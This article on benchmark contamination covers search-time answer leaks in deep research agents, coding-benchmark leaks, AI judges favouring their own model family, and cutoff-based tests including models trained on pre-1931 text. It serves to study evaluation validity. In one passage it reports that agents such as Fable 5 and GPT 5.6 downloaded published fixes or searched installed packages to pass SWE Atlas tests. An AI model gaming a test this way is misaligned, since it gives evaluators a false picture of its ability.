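Keeping a benchmark out of the training data is not enough if the model can look it up. *Deep research agents* are models that search the web in several steps before they answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied such agents on medical questions and distinguished three levels of contamination:

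- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include a site that hosts test data or examination questions. The researchers detect this from the web addresses.
- **Question context:** the agent retrieves the question's wording or the article it came from, but not the answer. They detect this by finding the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question.
- **Explicit answer:** the agent retrieves the question together with its answer. Another language model judges whether this has happened. On one benchmark, it found 83% of the cases that people had identified and raised no false alarms.

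They ran one agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six benchmarks. The questions with an explicit answer leak, and the agent's accuracy with and without web search, were as follows:

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (8%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |
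| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (3%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part | 149 | 3 (2%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (1%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Only finding explicit answers helped the agent consistently. On MedMCQA, its current answer was right in 19% of cases when it found the solution and in 79% one step later, though the first figure is low partly because having no answer yet counted as wrong. Finding a benchmark site made little consistent difference. On MedQA, the agent did worse on questions where it found one, 88% against 93%, perhaps because it searches longer when a question is hard.

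Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores on Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. That figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no benchmark site turned up. This comparison assumes that the two sets of questions are equally hard. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so unless the detector missed some, those answers added at most 2 points.

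Leaked answers probably inflated the agent's score more on MedMCQA than on MedXpertQA. On MedMCQA, the agent got about 481 of its 507 leaked questions right. If it would have scored 84% on them without the leaks, as it did on questions where it found only a benchmark site, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its overall score. If it would have scored only 72%, as it does without search, they added about 5.4. Either way, most of the 15 points it gained from searching came from something else. On MedXpertQA, leaked answers can explain at most about one of the 12 points gained.

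Frequent leaks don't always inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 questions in MedQA, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without. The bigger problem is that nobody can tell from the 99% how well the agent would research a question whose answer isn't online.

Coding agents can look up answers too. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes a benchmark in which agents write tests for existing software. Scale Labs chose projects whose licences it expected to discourage companies from using the code as training data. But such licences don't stop agents from looking up answers during the test, and in July 2026 Scale Labs had to change the dataset because models such as Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 had begun to download the published fixes or look for them in installed software packages.

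Answers to SWE-bench tasks are fairly easy to find on the web. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, ran 40 web searches for 20 of the tasks. In 35 searches, the first ten results included a page connected with the task, and 7 searches led directly to the solution. These results don't show that any agent had looked for the answers.

They also audited nine setups on a public leaderboard for agents and confirmed leaks in four of them. In these cases the testers' own software had let test material into places such as the prompts or worked examples, so the agents didn't need to search or remember anything. Wang and colleagues recommend testing agents on a closed collection of documents and publishing every search the agents make. These measures would help against web leaks but wouldn't stop testers from putting the answer in the prompt.

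### When a clue is part of the job

Bug reports also sometimes name the faulty file, which an agent would otherwise have to find before fixing the bug. Yang and colleagues found that 63 of 199 SWE-bench Verified issues (31.7%) named at least one file that the real fix changed. That looks like a serious leak in a test of whether a model can find bugs.

However, they matched each benchmark task with a control, an ordinary bug fix from the same project that wasn't part of SWE-bench. The two fixes were at most a year apart, the number of files they changed differed by at most one, and their issues differed in length by at most 200 words. Among these ordinary issues, 57 of 199 (28.6%) also named the file. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 9, so benchmark issues may name the file no more often than ordinary ones.

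Users often name the file because they have seen it in an error message, and a programmer who gets the report can use that information. Whether it counts as a leak depends on the claim, as it did with the skill that the mathematician's daughter learned at home. Suppose that a model finds the right file 95% of the time when the issue names it and 60% of the time when it doesn't:

| Issues | Share that name the file | Right file found |
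|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| Ordinary work | 28.6% | 70.0% |
| No issue names the file | 0% | 60.0% |

The benchmark overstates the model's success by about one point if the claim is that it can handle bug reports as users write them, and by 11 points if the claim is that it can find bugs without the clue. The control group shows whether the clue is more common in the test than in the work the test represents, but it can't settle which claim to make.

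The same comparison helps with web search. A coding agent should look up documentation, as a programmer would. But if it passes a test by downloading the published fix, it has relied on something that won't exist for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Medical research is less clear-cut. Valyu Deep Research found no leaked answers on the first 100 MedQA questions, but it had a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from published research papers. If a doctor asks a question that a paper has already answered, the agent should find that paper. But the same search invalidates a test of whether the agent can reach conclusions that nobody has published.

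Yang and colleagues also used their control group to look for contamination. An earlier study had found that models name the right file more often for SWE-bench Verified than for tasks from outside the benchmark, which could mean that they remember the benchmark's fixes. Yang and colleagues removed every pair in which either issue named the file, plus one pair whose two issues had the same underlying problem. They then asked two models to name up to three files using only the issue and the project's name.

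| Model | Benchmark | Control | Gap in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 (−3 to 23) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 (−7 to 21) |

Both models did better on the benchmark, but with only 100 pairs left after screening, either gap could be due to chance. If GPT-4.1's gap stayed at 10 points, it would take about 170 pairs for the confidence interval to exclude zero. Besides reducing the number of pairs, the screening left shorter benchmark issues, averaging 172 words compared with 328 for those it removed.

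A larger sample would still leave two problems. People had selected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified partly for their clear descriptions, which make the right file easier to guess and could produce a gap without any contamination. The control fixes were also public and date from before GPT-4.1's training data ends, so the model may have seen both groups. In that case, the comparison would not reveal contamination that affected them equally. Bugs reported after the training data ends would make a cleaner control, although the projects may have changed by then, which alone could make newer bugs harder.

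## 2025 to 2026: AI judges that favour models from their own family

A program can test whether an agent has fixed a bug, but not whether an essay is persuasive or a summary is clear. Developers often have another language model grade such answers because human graders are slow and expensive. This can inflate a model's score if it learned to write from the judge or a related model, because the judge may reward the familiar style. The mathematician's daughter benefited in a similar way when she picked up her mother's way of talking and the examiner took it for talent.

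In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Careful testers run each comparison twice with the order swapped, since many judges favour whichever answer comes first. In *rubric grading*, the judge reads one answer and marks it against a list of yes-or-no criteria.

An AI judge may favour its own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that this bias is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own text. Testers can avoid it by never letting a model grade itself, but related models are harder to avoid. Developers often train a new model on an older model's text, or build it by training the older one further. They also release models in series, whose members usually share a design and much of their training data.

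### Students of the judge

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) created such relationships deliberately. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The three "students" differed only in their teacher. The teachers then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, two sets of mostly open-ended questions.

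Write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i. The preference leakage score for two teachers is

AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] ÷ 2

score = ½ × {[WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] ÷ AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] ÷ AVG(j, i)}

Here is an example with invented win rates for two teachers, X and Y:

| | Judge X | Judge Y | Average | Own teacher's excess over the average |
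|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student of X | 70% | 50% | 60% | 10 ÷ 60 = 16.7% |
| Student of Y | 30% | 50% | 40% | 10 ÷ 40 = 25.0% |

The score is the average of the last column, 20.8%. If the students had been evenly matched, the score would have equalled the gap between the two judges, 20 points.

A better student wins more often under both judges, so a difference in quality can't produce a positive score by itself. But the score doesn't show which judge is biased. In the example, X might favour its own student by 20 points while Y is fair, or the other way round. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Gemini favoured its students most relative to these human verdicts, and Llama least.

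The score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Li and colleagues suggest that students pick up more from a teacher with a distinctive style.

They then varied how the judge was related to the teacher, using the students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation of the teacher to the judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
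| Teacher is a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher is a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the judge's student wrote the training answers for another model, and the judge favoured this "grandchild" almost as much as the student itself.

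The smaller differences in the table may not mean much. Rewording the judges' instructions moved the same-model score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%, so 19.3% and 22.3% are practically the same. The 2.8% is also hard to interpret, because the judges from other series were older and probably weaker. A judge that picks more at random gives win rates closer to 50%, which lowers the score without making the judge fairer.

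Much of the preference seems to be for writing style. When another model rewrote the answers to change their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Yet the judges did no better than chance when asked to identify their own students' answers, even though the answers contained enough clues for a small classifier trained for the purpose to tell the three students apart 82% of the time.

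### Holding the answer fixed and changing the judge

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) looked for family preference among existing models, without training any students. They used the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. A judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No model graded its own answers.

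The difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others is a simple measure of bias, but it can also reflect how strong the family is. Support is the average share of a comparison that a family wins. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501. By this measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair, but Qwen was also the strongest family in the contest and Yi the weakest.

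Awuni and colleagues instead kept the candidate the same and compared the judges:

lift for family f = support from its own judge − average support from the other three judges

Suppose a judge's support for a candidate is 0.5 + b + g, where b is the candidate's general strength and g is the extra support from that particular judge. Every judge's figure for the candidate includes the same b, so subtracting one judge's figure from another's removes b.

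| Candidate | Own family's judge | Other three judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

The lifts for Qwen and Yi are the same. The average over the four families is 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

This may understate the preference, because Awuni and colleagues counted a paired comparison as a tie if swapping the order of the answers changed the winner, which happened in 55.4% of cases. The average lift among the rest was 0.211, but those comparisons are a selected group and come disproportionately from judges that were less affected by the order.

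Other studies have found smaller or less consistent effects. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges gave their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than other judges did, but a Qwen judge gave its family a win rate 2.8 points lower. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used newer judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, and found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family.

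### A preference for predictable text

One possible reason for the lift is that models can predict text from related models more easily. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word), and Awuni's judges assigned, on average, about twice the probability to tokens in their own family's answers as to tokens in other families' answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites earlier evidence that judges tend to give more predictable text higher scores.

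Awuni and colleagues estimated the effect of family with a regression that controlled for the candidates' strength, style and length. The coefficient for belonging to the judge's family was 0.299 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise an even chance of winning to about 57%. When they also controlled for the judge's *likelihood advantage*, which is how much more predictable one answer is to the judge than the other, the coefficient fell to 0.116, enough to raise an even chance to about 53%.

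Family may affect the verdict through predictability, so the 61% of the preference could still be bias rather than harmless familiarity. Controlling for predictability doesn't make the verdict fairer. Awuni and colleagues also warn that the 61% is not a causal share, partly because coefficients in this kind of model can change when a variable is added, even if that variable explains none of the effect.

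The remaining 0.116 could come from shared ideas about what a good answer should contain. It could also come from familiarity that the control missed, since the researchers measured predictability only over the first 400 characters of each answer. An experiment that varied how predictable answers were without changing their quality would help separate these explanations.

### Could the related judge be right?

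A related judge might instead be grading more accurately. A Qwen model's answer may include an obscure fact that a Qwen judge correctly accepts and the other judges mark as an error. Qwen's lift would then be positive because the other three judges underrated the answer. Comparing judges with one another can't rule this out, so the researcher needs human grades or an answer key.

Awuni and colleagues had people compare some of the answers without knowing which models wrote them. In the 248 usable comparisons, controlling for the human verdict changed the family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. If the related judges had been responding to quality that people also recognised, the coefficient should have fallen. The evidence is useful but not decisive, because the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the answers they graded, and the analysis left out the rest.

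Mathematics and programming allow a stricter test. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models compare their own answers with other models' on problems where exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

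A model that has failed a problem may find any wrong answer to it convincing, so that 86% may not all be favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) checked this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The average probability that Qwen2.5-72B voted for a wrong mathematics answer was 54% when the answer was its own and 34% when it was another model's. Only the 20-point difference counts as self-preference, and it comes from just 20 problems. Across all their tests, this control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported.

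The same control would work for model families. Suppose a judge prefers a wrong answer to the right one 40% of the time when the wrong answer comes from a model in its own family, and 36% of the time when an equally wrong answer comes from an unrelated model. Family preference then accounts for 4 percentage points, and the other 36 reflect the judge's inability to grade the question.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) came close to this test in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often a judge passed answers that had failed the program's check, and divided the rate for other models in the judge's family by the rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no family preference.

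| Judge | Following instructions (IFEval) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 |

A judge that passes failing code is making an error, not recognising hidden quality, but GPT-5's ratio still needs some caution. GPT-5 graded 97% of the coding tests correctly, so the ratio compares two fairly rare mistakes. Its only relative in the study, GPT-oss-120B, was also strong at coding, and a strong model's errors may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this for GPT-5's own code, using only tests that both GPT-5 and a rival of similar ability had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code, depending on the rival. Subtle errors therefore don't seem to explain all of its self-preference, though the researchers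 didn't repeat the check for GPT-oss-120B.

### Mixed panels, unrelated judges and checkable answers

A mixed panel reduces the effect of any one judge's preference for its own family. If one judge in four adds 6.7 points to the scores of models from its family, the panel's average for those models rises by about 1.7 points. When every competing family has one judge, these increases roughly cancel, but a model from a new family with no judge on the panel is at a disadvantage. Awuni and colleagues found that including a judge related to one candidate but not to its opponent changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

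Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges from different families that decided by majority vote. On the coding tests, the ratio for GPT-5's own code fell from 20 with GPT-5 as the only judge to 4 with the panel. The ratio may have fallen partly because the panel made more mistakes about unrelated models, since four of the five judges were less accurate than GPT-5 and one was only 65% accurate. On IFEval, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

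Excluding related judges is a more direct remedy, and the low scores for distantly related judges in Li's experiment give it some support. Pombal and colleagues found another sign that relatives matter when they graded medical conversations using a panel's verdict as the answer key. GPT-5's measured self-preference ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 after they removed its relative from the panel, apparently because the relative had made some of the same mistakes, which hid them. Neither result shows that excluding relatives brings rankings closer to human ones, which would be the most useful test.

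Testers also have to know which models are related, but developers rarely disclose which models they used as teachers. Li and colleagues found that leakage rose with the share of a teacher's text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Not every model from another family is a good check on a judge, either. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had a second model review a judge's verdicts for biases other than family favouritism, such as deference to authority, and found that the best reviewer from another family depended on the bias.

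Telling the judge to be impartial doesn't seem to help. Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related model than wrongly rejected it, using human verdicts as the standard. The difference was 17.8 points at first and 18.3 after a warning against bias. Having the judge reason step by step reduced it to 15.6. Chen and colleagues also found that reasoning reduced self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results once they controlled for the difficulty of the question. The best method in Li's comparison estimated the bias from a separate set of similar cases and adjusted for it, which reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

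Checkable answers remove this bias only if a program checks them. Pombal's AI judges had precise criteria and still made mistakes in favour of models from their own family. For questions with a short correct answer, giving the judge a reference answer is a good compromise, as in Chandak's answer matching. Essays have no such reference answer, so people still need to grade at least a sample of them.

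## 2025 to 2026: Using dates to separate discovery from recall

To make sure nobody has seen the answers, an examiner can ask about something that hasn't happened yet. The same idea works for language models. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date when its training data is supposed to end. If the cutoff is in June and an election takes place in September, a model that names the winner without searching the web must have predicted or guessed the result.

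Researchers can compare an existing model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. They can also train a new model only on old text and see whether it arrives at things that people discovered later.

### When a model does no worse after its cutoff

A model that has memorized test answers should do worse on questions from after its training cutoff, where memory can't help. Researchers have found such drops on several benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, a set of dated problems from programming contests. They often take a drop as a sign of contamination, but the absence of one doesn't necessarily mean a benchmark is clean.

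Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *Test of Time*, show why that doesn't follow. They collected mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025, and had the model o4-mini turn theorems from them into 1,643 multi-step questions. The eight models they tested had probably trained on many of the older papers, but their accuracy averaged 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers posted after the cutoff.

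The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same papers, and the drop mostly appeared. Three models' scores fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after their cutoffs, and three others' fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points on papers from an earlier benchmark. Rewording could also remove a drop. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on LiveCodeBench problems from after their cutoffs, but the difference was no longer clear when o4-mini reworded the problems without changing the solutions.

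OLMo 2's training data is public, so the researchers could check what it contained. They chose 40 papers from it and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's handling of each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the questions that o4-mini wrote. A benchmark can therefore use papers from a model's training data without the model recalling them.

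In that case the model has seen the material, but its score may be barely inflated. If its score does not drop after the cutoff, that is some evidence that memory did not help, but not proof. The researchers suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier. If those questions were 5 points easier, and memory added 3 points on the older ones, the model would still score 2 points higher after its cutoff.

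### Fresh knowledge that looks like leakage

A drop in scores on later questions doesn't prove leakage either. In a *backtest*, researchers ask a model to forecast an event that has already happened, as if the date were earlier. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. When they split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, which testers would normally read as leakage.

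The likely reason is that a model's information goes out of date. A model whose data ends in March has the March opinion polls, which are a better guide to an election in May than to one in November. Zhang and Stadie call this effect *recency*, and it is a legitimate advantage.

They measure error by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For questions from before the cutoff,

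observed error = honest error − leakage

where the honest error is what the model would have scored without leaked information. Suppose the average error is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. The honest error might have been 0.20 throughout, with leakage hiding 0.05 of it. Or it might have been 0.15 before the cutoff because the model's knowledge was fresher, with no leakage at all. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, and asking more questions would only measure the 0.15 more precisely. The school that tested the mathematicians' children faced the same difficulty, because its scores alone couldn't separate a leak from a real difference in ability.

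### Finding a reference outside the scores

One way to separate them is to look closely at the cutoff itself. Fresh knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there points to leakage. Another is to find a control model that can't have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge goes stale in the same way:

leakage = rise in the tested model's error − rise in the control's error

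If the tested model's error rises by 0.05 across the cutoff and the control's by 0.04, leakage accounts for the remaining 0.01. A weak control can inflate this estimate. If it has too little information about current events to benefit from recency, its error may not rise, and the whole 0.05 will look like leakage. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in a Qwen model when they used GPT-5 as the control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

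They tested their methods by planting a leak. They trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the copy that saw the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. However, the leak had improved the first copy's forecasts on the affected questions by only 0.024 on average. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so that copy had also learned to favour "no". This made its forecasts worse after the cutoff, which enlarged the jump. A jump can therefore reveal a leak but overstate its effect on the score.

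Even a vague memory can help a lot. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that did happen, for an error of 0.6² = 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09. A forecast that would have been 95% without the memory has an error of only 0.0025, which leaves almost nothing to gain. Similarly, in the planted experiment, the largest dose of leaked documents helped about 13 times as much on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth.

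The clearest sign of forecasting leakage in a real model was a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff, measured against forecasts that related models made before the outcomes were known. However, only 60 questions fell on one side of the cutoff, and a comparison with unrelated models gave a smaller jump that could be chance. Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump for three other leading models, but their tests could have missed a leak smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. On the original LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each showed a jump of about 9 percentage points at their own cutoffs and no significant jump at other dates. This pattern is much better evidence of leakage than a general decline in scores.

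### Dating the reasons for a forecast

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leakage in the reasons a model gives for its prediction. They split the explanation into single claims and search for when each claim first became public. They also estimate a weight for each claim by giving the model different combinations of the other claims and averaging how much the prediction changes when they add it. The leakage rate is the share of the total weight that belongs to claims that became public after the forecast date. If one late claim has a weight of 0.3 and two earlier claims have 0.1 each, the rate is 60%.

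Researchers told three models to use only information from before a given date. Leakage rates were between 1.0% and 5.2% on 1,942 old questions. On 827 questions with outcomes after every model's cutoff, leakage rates were 0.2% to 0.6%, so the method raised few false alarms.

Letting the models search the web, with a filter meant to return only older pages, raised the leak rates on the old questions to between 4.7% and 13.1%. The rates reached 17% to 19% on the newer questions, and those leaks must have come from the search because the models couldn't remember the outcomes. The filter can let leaks through because web pages can carry the wrong date, or their owners may have edited them since.

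The researchers also built a system that searches for older evidence, discards late claims and makes its prediction from what remains. They tried it with a Qwen model on three tasks. Each task has its own scoring scale, so only changes within a row mean anything:

| Task | Score when told to respect the date | Score with late claims discarded | Leakage rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares by their return from December 2019 to June 2020 | 0.704 | 0.613 | 26% to 12% |
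| Estimating basketball salaries | 0.635 | 0.695 | 59% to 13% |
| Predicting US Supreme Court decisions | 0.815 | 0.818 | 12% to 6% |

A random ranking of shares would score 0.5 on average, so the model lost about 45% of its apparent skill on that task. Nobody in December 2019 could have planned for the pandemic, so leakage is a convincing explanation. The salary estimates improved, presumably because the search found earlier contracts to compare.

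This method checks only the reasons the model writes down. A model could rank airline shares low because its training data covered their collapse in 2020, but cite only the airlines' debts in 2019, and every claim would pass. A low leakage rate is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

### Remembering growth without forecasting it better

In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) studied models that read statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve to help estimate economic growth in the current quarter. They tested the models' memory by providing only the name of a past quarter and asking whether growth had been above 2%.

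A model trained only on text up to 2011 had an AUC of 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, where guessing would score about 0.5. This is perhaps because it had learned general associations with different dates and periods. Across all quarters, it scored 0.64, while seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. The lowest of those seven scores is well above chance, but only 0.02 above the score of a model whose training text ended before most of the quarters.

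The fairest comparison used a series of models, with each question given to a model whose training data ended before the outcome. Six of the seven modern models beat this series by more than chance would explain, so they probably remembered something about which years had strong growth.

That memory had no clear effect on the forecasts. With readings from models that could have been trained on the outcomes, the error in growth estimates ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower. But with only 50 quarters of data, the main test could reliably detect only improvements of about 9% to 13%, so memory may have made the forecasts look slightly better or had no effect. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring memory directly, by comparison with models that couldn't have been trained on the answers.

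They also found a reason to distrust published cutoffs. They could find no Federal Reserve document dated after 2 November 2022 in OLMo 2's main training data, although the model's stated cutoff is about a year later. If the data becomes sparse before the stated cutoff, a search for a jump at that date may miss the leak.

### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

If a model is trained only on old text, researchers can test it on decades of later discoveries. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web text.

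The researchers tested both kinds of model on HumanEval, the test of short Python programs, giving them a few Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each problem. Models trained on old text did far worse than their twins but improved slowly with size. The old-text models' correct answers were all single-line programs or small changes to an example. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

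There were no digital computers in 1930, so talkie can hardly have recalled this program. Levine and colleagues think the answer suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. But it may have been lucky, because a model that makes the right change in only 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts. The share of attempts that succeeded would be better evidence than a single success.

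Removing knowledge-test questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap between talkie and its twin. The researchers suspect that differences in subject matter and errors in scanned text explain much of the rest. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

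### How later facts get into old text

An earlier version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and talkie-1930 contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Its makers had filtered the text for anachronisms, but later information can still get in when a modern document has the wrong date or an old book includes a later editor's introduction or footnotes. Modern transcription software can also insert facts that aren't on the page.

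In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two such leaks to their likely sources. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. It nevertheless had information about Czechoslovakia becoming a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The library records sometimes gave the year a series began instead of the year of each volume, so a journal of the House of Representatives that started in 1789 could bring in text from the 1960s.

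Modern influence can also enter when a model is trained to answer questions. Talkie's makers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during training, and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version answered in lists, like a modern web article. As with the AI judges that favour familiar writing, a modern model used in training can pass on its style even if it never mentions a modern fact.

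Luo and colleagues were stricter. Apart from common words such as "the", they required every word in an answer to come from the old passage it was based on. But a modern model still helped choose which answers were good enough to use, so the selection may reflect some modern taste.

They then asked the models about 1,744 historical events. TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of 20.3% of events from before its cutoff and 0.6% of later ones, compared with 53.3% and 0.9% for talkie. The low rates for later events can understate leakage, because the models also fail to recall many events from before their cutoffs. If they recall leaked events as often as those earlier ones, about 3% of later events leaked into TypewriterLM's training data and about 2% into talkie's. The real shares could be higher, since leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and are harder to recall.

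Outsiders could look for such leaks if they had the training text. When talkie came out, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, hoped its makers would release its training text, since that text is out of copyright.

### Modern tests in an old-fashioned voice

Models trained on old text also score lower because modern tests use modern English. Luo and colleagues examined this with HellaSwag, a benchmark that tests models on how a scene continues. They first removed questions on modern topics, which hardly changed most models' scores. They then had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in 1800s prose, so that a character might bake biscuits at the hearth instead of cookies.

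| Model | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (text up to 1900) | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie-1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 66.2% | 54.0% |

GPT-2 XL's lead over TypewriterLM fell from 12 points to about one. The rewriting may have changed the difficulty of some questions, but that alone wouldn't explain why old models improved and modern ones got worse. Part of the original gap came from the language each model was trained on, just as intelligence tests favoured children who heard the tests' vocabulary at home.

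### What an Einstein test would need

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) outlines such a test. Researchers would remove general relativity from the training data and supply only earlier observations and consistency requirements. The model would have to come up with principles similar to Einstein's.

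The training text would have to be unusually clean, because a single misdated physics book could give away the answer. Even the makers of old-text models have trouble with this. The model page *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard GPT-1900 includes some post-1900 data, and its author trained a separate version without it.

Disguising the problem for a modern model is not a reliable alternative. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model had to pick which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation, in episodes such as Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's aether. It was right 87% of the time when the researchers named everything and 48% when they replaced the names, where guessing would give 50%. Even then, it got the relativity episode right every time, because the algebra was still recognizable. The averages are rough, with only five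 episodes and 60 trials per condition, but the disguise failed on exactly the kind of case an Einstein test would use.

The questions must not contain the discovery either. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version of GPT-1900 that learned to reason about experiments its old physics can't explain, such as those on the photoelectric effect. This tests reasoning, but somebody who knew modern physics had already picked out the important experiments. In 1911, physicists had many unexplained results and didn't know which required a new theory. A fairer test would include puzzles that turned out to be measurement errors or had ordinary explanations, so that the model had to decide which ones mattered.

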